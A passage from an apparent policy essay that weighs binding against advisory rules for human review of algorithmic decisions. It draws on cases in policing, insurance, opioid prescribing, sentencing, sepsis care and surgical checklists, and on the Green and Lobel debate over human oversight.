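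An audit in Detroit could answer some of this question. The agreement required the audit to cover every arrest and warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and to record whether the police had independent evidence in each case. The results would provide the first proper compliance rate in this field for a duty to check. The department confirmed in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. It also told the site that it has no figures on how many of its searches led to an arrest or conviction.

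### Insurers and the 1.2-second review

A detective may not check a machine's advice because he doesn't know what checking involves. In American health insurance, companies have allegedly organised the work so that their reviewers could hardly check at all.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered a test or treatment justified. If the claim didn't fit, the system marked it for refusal and a company doctor signed the refusal. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

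Cigna replied that the system only sorted claims for common, inexpensive procedures, that it did not use AI, and that nobody went without care because patients had already had the treatment. If that description is right, the case is not evidence about modern AI, but it is still good evidence that requiring a doctor's signature does not ensure that the doctor reviews the claim. Cigna's doctors took 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short for even a skilled and well-meaning doctor to exercise independent judgment on a patient's file. The reviewer imagined earlier, who approves 300 refusals a day, has 80 times as long for each one.

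Patients sued in California in 2023, arguing that their plans had promised them a decision by a doctor. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge considered whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful and did not decide whether it had occurred.

The dispute over UnitedHealth is about a duty that arose within the company to follow a machine's advice. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so a case manager who thought a patient needed another week had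 good reason not to press for it.

UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. The families of deceased patients sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The judge did not rule on the facts.

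The lawsuit is best known for alleging that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and the plaintiffs themselves estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be much lower. It could also be high, because there is no record of what the right decision was for patients who never appeal, just as there is none for defendants whom judges detain.

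### Experiments with planted errors

Experimenters can avoid that problem by planting the errors themselves. In the largest test of people overseeing unfair recommendations, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's help. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

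In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the system. This suggests that some of them did check the system's advice, but for something other than fairness. A loan officer who looks only for applicants likely to repay may read every file carefully and never notice that the system marks down foreigners. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case, because detecting it requires comparing cases.

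Individual errors in medical advice are easier to spot, but doctors miss them too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians had sound advice for every case, while the other half had advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were about 85% with sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. The training may have helped somewhat, which the trial couldn't test because it had no untrained group, but it didn't stop flawed advice from lowering the physicians' scores.

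Explanations haven't done much better. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. It still fell by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, even though those areas often had nothing to do with the disease. The model was a simple image classifier, older than today's systems, but the result resembles the more recent one in which plausible citations led physicians to abandon correct answers in dermatology.

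Making people think before they see the AI's answer is the most promising change. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to commit to their own answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and others had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still followed a good deal of it. They also liked their versions of the system less. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but a rule also has to work for people who don't.

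Choosing ingredients is very different from reading scans or making arrests, and nobody's job depended on the answer. But Detroit's rule on line-ups requires a similar order of work. A supervisor has to find evidence against the suspect before a witness sees his face, when nobody yet has a confident identification to defend.

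## Do binding rules change decisions more than advisory ones?

Binding rules usually differ from advisory ones in what they require as well as in their force, so simply comparing the two reveals little about the effect of making a rule binding. The best evidence comes from cases in which a rule's legal or technical force changed while its content stayed much the same. These cases come from opioid prescribing, criminal sentencing, emergency care and surgery. None involves modern AI, and some apply to AI-assisted decisions much better than others.

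### Prescription databases

By 2021 every American state had a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that patients receive, according to *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*. A doctor who looks up a patient can see, for example, that he already gets the same painkiller from four other doctors. Some states only offered doctors the database, while others required them to check it before prescribing. Comparing the two groups of states is a fairly good test of a duty to consult an AI system. But a prescription history doesn't recommend anything, so the comparison can't show whether doctors would follow a recommendation they had seen.

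In the first year of Florida's voluntary prescription drug database, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login. After New York made checking its database compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000. Buchmueller and Carey (2017) report these figures in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* and test whether requiring checks also changed the prescriptions patients received.

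Buchmueller and Carey used a 5% sample of people with drug coverage under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, from 2007 to 2013. In those years 17 states set up a database without requiring doctors to use it, and ten states introduced a duty to consult one. Nine of the ten already had a database, so the duty was the main thing that changed. For each policy, they compared the change in the states that adopted it with the change in other states over the same period. For instance, if misuse fell by 10% in states with a new duty and by 2% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the duty would be a fall of about 8%.

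Insurance claims don't show whether a patient misuses a drug, so the researchers counted patterns that suggest misuse. The table gives the share of opioid users who showed each pattern in a half-year, and how much that share changed under a duty to consult.

| Pattern in a half-year | Share of opioid users | Change under a duty to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids from five or more prescribers | 2.3% | Down 8% |
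| Opioids from five or more pharmacies | About 0.5% | Down 16% |
| Refill more than a week early | Just under 9% | Down 6% |
| More than seven months' supply | Nearly 9% | Down 5% (weaker evidence) |
| Four or more visits to a doctor as a new patient | 1.3% | Down 14% |
| Very high average daily dose | 1.7% | No change |

These are relative changes in uncommon behaviour, so the 8% fall in the first row amounts to about two patients in every 1,000 who take opioids.

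Voluntary databases had no detectable benefit. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions showed worse results, with more patients using five or more pharmacies and more making four or more new-patient visits.

The wording of the duty also seems to have mattered. Five states required doctors to check the database for all opioids in all settings, three required a check only when the doctor was suspicious, and two covered only pain clinics or only methadone. The broad laws led to the largest reductions in the quantities patients obtained, though the differences between the types of law were not always statistically significant. A duty that depends on suspicion is a problem because the doctor may have no reason to be suspicious before checking the database.

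Other policies probably don't explain the results. Along with the duty, some states let assistants do the searching or updated their data more often, but those changes had little effect in states without the duty. The duty also made no difference to prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which few people misuse. Pharmacy shopping may have started to fall slightly before the laws took effect, perhaps because doctors were preparing for them.

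The evidence that the duty improved health is much weaker. Buchmueller and Carey found no significant fall in opioid poisonings, although most of the patterns in the table are more common among people who suffer a poisoning. They also found some evidence that patients got more of their opioids from doctors in other states, who generally couldn't see the home state's records.

Later findings are mixed. Shakya and Hodges found that a duty to consult prescription databases did not uniformly reduce retail sales of eight common opioids, according to Medical Xpress' *Do mandatory prescription drug monitoring programs effectively reduce opioid sales?* (2022). *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* identified eight studies of databases and opioid-related deaths. Four found a reduction in deaths, and four found an increase or no change.

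Some of the side effects may be serious. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* links supply restrictions to less misuse of prescription opioids. But deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine rose after states adopted policies that included laws on database access, possibly because some people switched to illegal drugs. *Opioid deprescribing* adds that checking can strain patients' trust and leave pain undertreated. Much of this research covers databases in general, and illegal fentanyl was spreading during the same years, so it's hard to tell how much of the harm came from the duty to consult.

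Doctors don't always obey binding rules. *Examining Statewide Opioid Prescribing Limits and Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Mandates* (Hoppe, Tolle and colleagues, 2025) found that prescribers in Colorado mostly kept to the state's legal limit of seven days on opioid prescriptions, but made a legally required database check for only 13.1% of second prescriptions. This may be because a pharmacist can see at once that a prescription is for too many days, whereas finding a missed check means comparing prescriptions with search records.

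### Sentencing before and after Booker

In 2005 the US Supreme Court made a binding set of sentencing rules advisory, but judges still had to do the same calculation. The case can inform how we think about risk scores and other calculated recommendations in court. An important difference is that the sentencing rules express a policy about how much punishment a crime deserves, whereas a prediction can turn out to be wrong.

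Until the late 1980s, federal judges could set sentences within very wide limits, and the same defendant could expect three years from one judge and twenty from another. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write the Federal Sentencing Guidelines. Under the guidelines, the judge starts with a base level for the offence and adjusts it for details such as obstructing justice, which raises the level, or accepting responsibility, which lowers it. The judge also places the defendant in one of six categories based on criminal record. A table gives a sentencing range in months for each combination of level and category.

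A robbery starts at level 20, and obstructing the investigation adds two levels. At level 22, the sentencing range is 41 to 51 months for somebody with little or no criminal record and 84 to 105 months for somebody in the highest criminal-history category.

Until 2005 the judge had to choose a sentence within the range unless the case had some feature that the commission hadn't adequately considered. Prosecutors could appeal against a sentence below the range, and defendants against one above it. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the system violated the right to a jury trial because it required judges to find facts that raised the sentence. The Court remedied this by making the guidelines "effectively advisory". Judges still had to consider the range but no longer had to follow it.

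The Court loosened the system further in 2007. Appeal courts could presume that a sentence inside the range was reasonable, but not that one outside it was unreasonable. Judges could also depart from the range because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used records of almost 400,000 defendants to measure how much sentences depended on the judge. Most federal courts assign cases more or less at random, so, as in the bail study, consistent differences in sentencing between judges in the same courthouse probably come from the judges rather than their cases. Yang found that the differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory.

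Yang (2013), *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, an earlier draft covering 270,334 cases, breaks the increase down by period. The two middle columns below show how much longer the expected sentence was with a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average (harsher than about five in six colleagues). The last column shows how much more often a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average went below the range when the prosecutor had not asked for a lower sentence to reward the defendant's cooperation.

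| Period | Guidelines | Extra months, all cases | Extra months, no mandatory minimum | Extra below-range sentences (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Dec 2007 – Sep 2009 | Advisory, looser appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

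The gap in sentence length did double, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*. This counts against the view that advisory guidelines caused the increase, because in 2003 Congress had made it harder to depart from the guidelines. When prosecutors didn't charge an offence with a mandatory minimum sentence, the gap was almost the same at the end of the period as just before *Booker*.

The last column fits that view much better. Judges differed less in how often they sentenced below the range when appeal courts supervised them closely, and differed more once the guidelines became advisory. The change in legal force therefore seems to have affected judges' decisions to depart from the range, while sentence length also depended on what prosecutors charged. In the published article, Yang calls charging a likely and prominent source of the disparities, because prosecutors appear to choose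 when to seek a mandatory minimum partly based on who the judge is.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure these differences. In an earlier study of ten Boston judges, Ryan Scott calculated how much of the variation in sentences the judge's identity explained, and he also found a large increase. Yang objects that this measure doesn't translate into months of prison and that several of Scott's results were not statistically significant. Boston also had a larger increase than the average court. Yang's own method had no comparison group, because *Booker* applied to all federal judges on the same day, so other changes at about that time could have contributed to the increase. Yang also excluded some small courthouses and those where the assignment of cases didn't look random, and the draft's main sample included only about half of all cases.

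More uniform sentences aren't necessarily better. If every judge gives five years for a crime that deserves two, the sentences are uniform but too long. One of the 2007 cases concerned a guideline that treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Judges who thought this unjust had to apply it while the guidelines were binding. The legal scholars Amy Baron-Evans and Kate Stith credit *Booker* with making sentencing more rational and transparent. In a 2010 survey, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one, though judges probably like having discretion.

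On the other hand, a defendant who gets an extra five months because of the judge he was assigned has a reasonable complaint, even if the average sentence is now fairer. Measuring the gap between judges' sentences can't settle this argument, because nobody can observe the correct sentence.

### New York's sepsis rules

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In 2013 New York required all its acute care hospitals to adopt protocols for recognising and treating it, including antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with signs of poor circulation, intravenous fluids within six. Hospitals also had to train staff and report to the state how often they followed the protocols and what happened to the patients. These rules resemble a requirement that hospitals act on an AI system's sepsis warnings. But New York introduced the training and reporting together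 with the duty to treat, so we can't tell how much of any change came from legal force alone.

*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, using about a million hospital admissions from 2011 to 2015. The share of sepsis patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states, so it fell by 1.4 percentage points more in New York.

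The main estimate is larger. Before the rules, mortality had been falling more slowly in New York than in the other states, so the researchers projected each trend forward and compared actual mortality with the projections. After they adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, New York's mortality by the last quarter of the study was 3.2 points lower than expected relative to the other states (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4).

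This estimate assumes that, without the rules, New York would have kept improving more slowly. When Kahn, Davis and colleagues compared New York only with states that had similar earlier trends, the estimates changed little but were no longer statistically significant. The researchers also suggest that the rules may mainly have corrected relatively poor care in New York. If so, a state with better hospitals would gain less.

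Many patients still didn't get the full treatment on time. According to *Decoding Sepsis*, compliance with the three-hour set of treatments rose from 53.4% to 64.7% over 27 months of New York's programme, and compliance with the six-hour set from 23.9% to 30.8%.

SEP-1, a federal measure that Medicare introduced in late 2015, had similar aims but achieved less. Under it, hospitals report whether they carried out a set of steps for sepsis patients. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* covers 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. Testing for lactate, a sign of severe sepsis, increased immediately after SEP-1 began, but the trend in antibiotic use did not change and patients were no more likely to survive. *Sepsis*, a critique of such mandates, cites a review that found as many as 141 tasks and up to three hours of documentation for a single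 patient.

The two programmes may have had different results because New York hospitals had to report deaths as well as paperwork. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* notes that the state publicly identifies hospitals with higher mortality than expected. A hospital can't lower its reported mortality just by completing paperwork, though it can by transferring patients who then die elsewhere. Kahn, Davis and colleagues found no sign that New York hospitals were sending more patients to nursing homes or rehabilitation centres. The hospitals and study methods also differed, so reporting deaths is only one possible explanation.

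### A near-hard stop for two drugs

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a software block in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. The trial is the closest case here to an AI-assisted decision, because the software intervened just as a clinician was about to act. But the software enforced a single, well-established warning. An AI system that recommends doses for every patient would probably be wrong more often, and in less predictable ways.

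The warning concerned prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, clinicians who ordered the combination met a near-hard stop, which they could usually override only by taking a further step such as calling the pharmacy. The other group continued with the hospitals' standard practice. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

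Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the near-hard stop, and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. The researchers assigned clinicians at random, so this result is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between states or periods.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had received treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The researchers considered the delays clinically important, though Penn Medicine reported that none of the patients came to harm.

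At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have produced the desired response, so the near-hard stop added roughly 85. There was one delay for every 21 extra orders it prevented. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the stop avoided, which can't be determined from the ordering figures. An abandoned order also counted as a success even if the patient needed both drugs.

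The later reviews of ordering software mentioned earlier add little evidence about blocks stronger than this one.

### Ontario's surgical checklists

When Ontario tried to get surgical teams to use a safety checklist, reported compliance was almost perfect, but there was little measurable benefit. A duty to check an AI's advice could have the same result, because a reviewer can sign a form, just as a team can complete a checklist, without giving it much thought.

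Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist to confirm basic safety steps for each operation. In a 2009 study, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% after hospitals introduced it, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Because the requirement was to report, a hospital that didn't use the checklist mostly risked embarrassment.

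*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals over three-month periods before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with anything like the halving in the 2009 study.

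After June 2010, hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. A coordinator at the hospital, such as an operating-room nurse, usually supplied the figures. Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the study, thought such high compliance unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Mortality there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, but teams may have skipped items more often in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

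Poor training may also have contributed. Ontario did not require formal team training, which several of the more successful programmes elsewhere included. But 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used some special programme or education when they introduced the checklist, so a complete lack of preparation can't be the explanation.

It's also possible that the checklist never worked as well as the 2009 study suggested. That study compared hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, without a control group, and participants knew researchers were watching. In Ontario, hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited until just before public reporting began. If compulsion had turned a useful tool into a formality, the early adopters should have had better results than the late ones, although some early adopters may also have been preparing for the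 ministry's plan.

### Why some mandates worked

Making a rule binding usually changed the act it covered. Doctors searched the databases, clinicians abandoned the drug orders, and judges stayed closer to the range while appeal courts could hold them to it. The cases are few and differ in many ways, so explanations of why rules succeeded or failed are partly guesswork, though some look more plausible than others.

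Binding rules seem to work better when someone other than the person bound can see a breach and act on it. The Philadelphia software detected every dangerous order, and prosecutors could read a sentence and appeal. In Ontario, by contrast, hospitals judged their own compliance. Colorado's low rate of database checks suggests that a record isn't enough if nobody looks at it. Kentucky's judges faced no penalty for rejecting the default of release, and they usually rejected it.

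A mandate also helps more where people aren't already doing what it requires. Hardly any doctors used the voluntary databases, and New York began with higher sepsis mortality than its neighbours. The death rate after surgery in Ontario was already below 1%, which left less room for a checklist to help.

Even when the people bound by a rule obey it, the final result may not improve, because everyone else is free to respond to the rule. Patients who couldn't get opioids from one doctor could cross a state border or buy heroin, and prosecutors' choice of charges still affected sentences when sentencing guidelines limited judges.

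The required act also has to be useful. Opening a database gives a doctor information she didn't have, but ticking a checklist helps only if the team has carried out the steps. A duty to check AI advice is more like the checklist, and making it binding could lead to more signatures without more checking. Detroit's settlement on facial recognition reduces this risk by requiring police to produce separate evidence.

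## What is the case for binding rules, and what speaks against it?

A binding rule can change what people do and still be bad, because it may require the wrong thing. The choice between binding and advisory rules therefore also depends on arguments about safety, fairness and blame. Most of these arguments support binding a particular party to a particular duty, and they are weaker as arguments for or against binding rules in general.

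### Rules that need everyone's obedience

Some protocols protect people only if everyone follows them. These should be binding, because anyone involved may have a reason to depart from the protocol, and nobody can rely on it if compliance is optional. In the Überlingen mid-air collision, for example, one crew followed its collision-avoidance system while the other followed the air traffic controller.

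Such a protocol can work without penalties only if nobody gains by breaking it. Driving on the right meets this condition, because drivers who expect everyone else to keep to the right have a good reason to do the same. An insurer, however, can gain by rushing its reviews. In an invented example, an insurer refuses 100,000 treatments a year, and a careful review takes ten minutes while a rushed one takes one. Careful review then needs an extra 15,000 hours of doctors' time a year, and if only one insurer pays for it, that insurer has higher costs than its rivals. A rule that binds all insurers removes this disadvantage.

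The argument doesn't cover most medical decisions, though, because an override there usually affects only one patient.

### Advice against pressure

Decision-makers also tend to ignore advice when somebody powerful wants the opposite. In Kentucky, elected judges mostly overrode a default of release, which voters may have opposed. Decision-makers will usually yield to such pressure if ignoring the advice has no consequences for them, so the rule needs to impose one.

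But somebody has to enforce the consequence of breaking a binding rule, and in a democracy that person often answers to the same voters as the judges. Voters may also be entitled to harsh judges if they want them. The best answer to these objections is that a legislature decides openly and for all defendants at once, whereas fear of a single notorious crime affects a judge case by case. Even so, Kentucky attached no penalty to its default, perhaps because lawmakers felt the same pressure as the judges.

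### Like cases and the right to complain

People with similar cases should get similar decisions. If following a system's advice is optional, two applicants with very similar files can get different answers because they have different caseworkers. A binding rule would prevent that. *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) calls consistency a basic pillar of the rule of law and cites "Refugee Roulette", a study of asylum decisions.

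Deciding which cases are alike is difficult. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, writes that judges, police officers and social workers must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances. These demands conflict, and there is no objectively correct balance between them. A defender of binding rules can answer that exceptions should be consistent too. If one caseworker departs from the advice for an applicant with a disabled child, every such applicant should benefit, and a written exception is the surest way to achieve that.

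But Haim also reports that legal reform has done little to improve consistency in American agencies, while the agencies' own internal measures have sometimes worked better. That weakens the argument for a statute, though an agency can make its internal rules binding on its staff.

Someone who wants to contest a decision usually has to show that the decision-maker broke a duty. Ignoring an advisory rule breaks no enforceable duty, so without a binding rule the person may have no legal claim. A loan applicant in the EU can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which is binding. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells American military and intelligence agencies to respect civil liberties when they use AI, but it explicitly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

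Green sees little value in a right to human review after an automated decision, because people have to request it after the decision has harmed them, and many lack the means or don't know that they can. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the plaintiffs estimate that very few patients appeal. A single challenge can still help many other people. The woman who asked SCHUFA for her data obtained a ruling on credit scores that applies across the EU.

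### Protection or blame for the professional

A binding rule may also protect a professional from her employer, who controls her pay and workload. If she won't approve a denial every 96 seconds, the employer can replace her when she can cite only her own standards, but if the law requires her to review each case individually, she can answer that her manager is asking her to break the law. This may be partly why a nurses' union sponsored California's AB 1979.

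The same duty can make her the person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The worker takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though she had little control over either.

Green describes something similar after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams. The companies behind the facial recognition system and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it. The detective did do poor work, but he hadn't chosen the software. The chief told a television programme that the problem was "a horrible investigation", although by Green's account he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

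Lawmakers can reduce this problem by choosing carefully whom to bind. Arizona's insurance law puts the duty on the medical director personally, which gives him grounds to resist pressure but exposes him to blame. Article 26 of the EU AI Act binds the bank and not its reviewer, so she is safer from blame but has no duty of her own to cite when a manager tells her to hurry. A law could instead bind the employer and forbid it to punish staff who insist on a proper review.

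### Signatures without judgment

Green mainly argues against rules that require human oversight. These rules are based on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm, but most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. The rules therefore don't prevent harm, but officials and the public believe they do, which makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms.

The argument draws on 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child protection.

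| What the documents do | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Even nominal human involvement avoids the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None defines "meaningful" precisely, and the usual ingredients either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

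In *Loomis*, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so courts have no reason to use a score that can't change any.

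This is a slightly hasty criticism of advice in general, because a score could prompt a judge to look at the file again without determining her decision. But if a tool made no difference in one case, that is a poor reason to trust it in others, where it might affect the decision.

People may also get worse at reviewing AI recommendations with practice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. On this view, human oversight can become "procedural theater".

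The evidence is too mixed to fully support Green's argument. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners corrected many wrong scores. A rule can also require more than a signature, as Detroit's now does by requiring independent evidence. The argument is strongest against rules that only require a person to look at the output and agree or disagree.

### Binding the institution first

Green instead proposes a binding rule for the institution. Before a government agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in a written report. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software is.

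For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should make most or all of the decisions. In the remaining cases, people should stay in charge and use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

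An agency that plans to have people oversee the algorithm would also have to show that people can do this. Researchers would normally test this on laypeople first and then on the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then review the report, and the agency couldn't start using the algorithm without approval. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

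Suppose a city rejected Green's ban on facial recognition but adopted the rest of the proposal. Before detectives ran any searches, the city would have to test whether they can recognise a false match in a photo line-up. It would probably learn, without arresting anyone, that they do badly because the software picks out lookalikes.

However, the process takes time, and until it ends people still get unaided human decisions, which may be worse. The supplier may also replace the tested version soon after approval, and a council may approve a weak tool because it is popular. Voters also have no obvious role in approving what private hospitals and insurers buy.

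### Rules that misfire and rules that age

Because lawmakers can't foresee every case, a binding rule will sometimes force a person to make a mistake she can see coming. The near-hard stop in Philadelphia delayed treatment for four patients.

People also make mistakes when they are free to use their own judgment, as most of the bail judges did. A fair assessment of a binding rule compares the mistakes it forces with those it prevents. The objection that binding rules force mistakes is strongest when the harm is irreversible and there is no time to ask for an exception.

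Rules also go out of date, because AI systems change faster than most laws. American agencies can amend guidance fairly easily, but they must put a legislative rule through public notice and comment. Haim points out that it is unclear whether an algorithm that binds an agency's own adjudicators counts as guidance or as a legislative rule.

One answer is to tie the rule to results, for example by requiring a second opinion while the system's error rate is above 2%. The rule then adjusts as the system improves, provided someone independent keeps measuring the error rate. A duty to give reasons should last longer, because people will want reasons even from a very accurate system.

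### Forbidding people to intervene

If a system does better alone than with a person supervising it, a rule that keeps the person in charge causes errors. Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that people should get the benefit of AI wherever it outperforms humans. Lobel concludes that institutions should then have a duty to use it, that the public should have a right to demand it, and that the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention.

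Lobel argues that policymakers hold AI to a double standard, examining its failures but rarely comparing them with those of the people it would replace. Lobel wants them to compare AI and humans on accuracy, how many people each can serve, how easily others can explain each one's decisions and trace its failures, how fast each is likely to improve, and who is liable. One example is a 2023 California bill that would have required human safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lobel supports the veto and considers job losses a real problem, but a separate one from safety.

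Aviation is the essay's main precedent. Airliners at high altitude may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. But the pilots can still take over, so this is a precedent for requiring automation, not for forbidding people to intervene. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically, without a judge, which is closer to what Lobel has in mind.

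Lobel and Green agree more than their conclusions suggest. Green also accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little judgment. Their claims about criminal justice may both be true. Lobel writes that tools like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, while Green cites studies in which risk assessments increased racial disparities. In those studies, judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so a tool might reduce disparities if judges always followed it but increase them if judges choose when to follow it.

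Green and Lobel disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Green would keep people in charge until an agency shows that the algorithm helps, while Lobel would also count the harm done by waiting. Suppose doctors at a group of hospitals miss 60 cancers a month and a tested system would miss 40. Over another year of study, the doctors would miss 240 more cancers than the system would, which is a good reason to finish the tests quickly.

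Prohibiting intervention still needs stronger evidence than permitting automation. A system that is better on average may fail badly for an unusual group of patients, and the prohibition would stop doctors from correcting the failures they notice. The prohibition would also be a binding rule, so Lobel's argument counts against rules that put a person in charge, not against binding rules in general.

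### Middle courses

"Comply or explain" is one of several kinds of rule that fall between a fixed command and advice. It lets an organisation depart from a rule if it publishes its reasons. For instance, if a regulator told insurers to give reviewers at least five minutes per refusal, an insurer with a better method could use it instead and explain why. This works well for rules that may have unintended effects or go out of date. It fails if nobody reads the explanations, and it does little for patients unless the regulator can reject bad ones.

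A presumptive default applies to individual decisions but lets the person deal with a case that nobody foresaw. Kentucky's experience suggests that a presumption changes little if people can freely depart from it. In Allegheny, staff corrected some of the tool's errors even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But a presumption creates extra work only for people who disagree, so it is a poor choice where the main danger is automation bias.

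Lawmakers can deal with ageing rules by making them expire on a fixed date unless renewed. Ordering a review is weaker, because the old rule stays in force if nobody acts on the review. But an expiry date can also end a useful protection, because its opponents only have to wait. For example, the federal court's power to enforce Detroit's facial recognition rules ends in June 2028 whether or not the police have improved. Expiry therefore suits a duty to follow a particular system, which will soon be obsolete, better than a duty to find independent evidence before an arrest.

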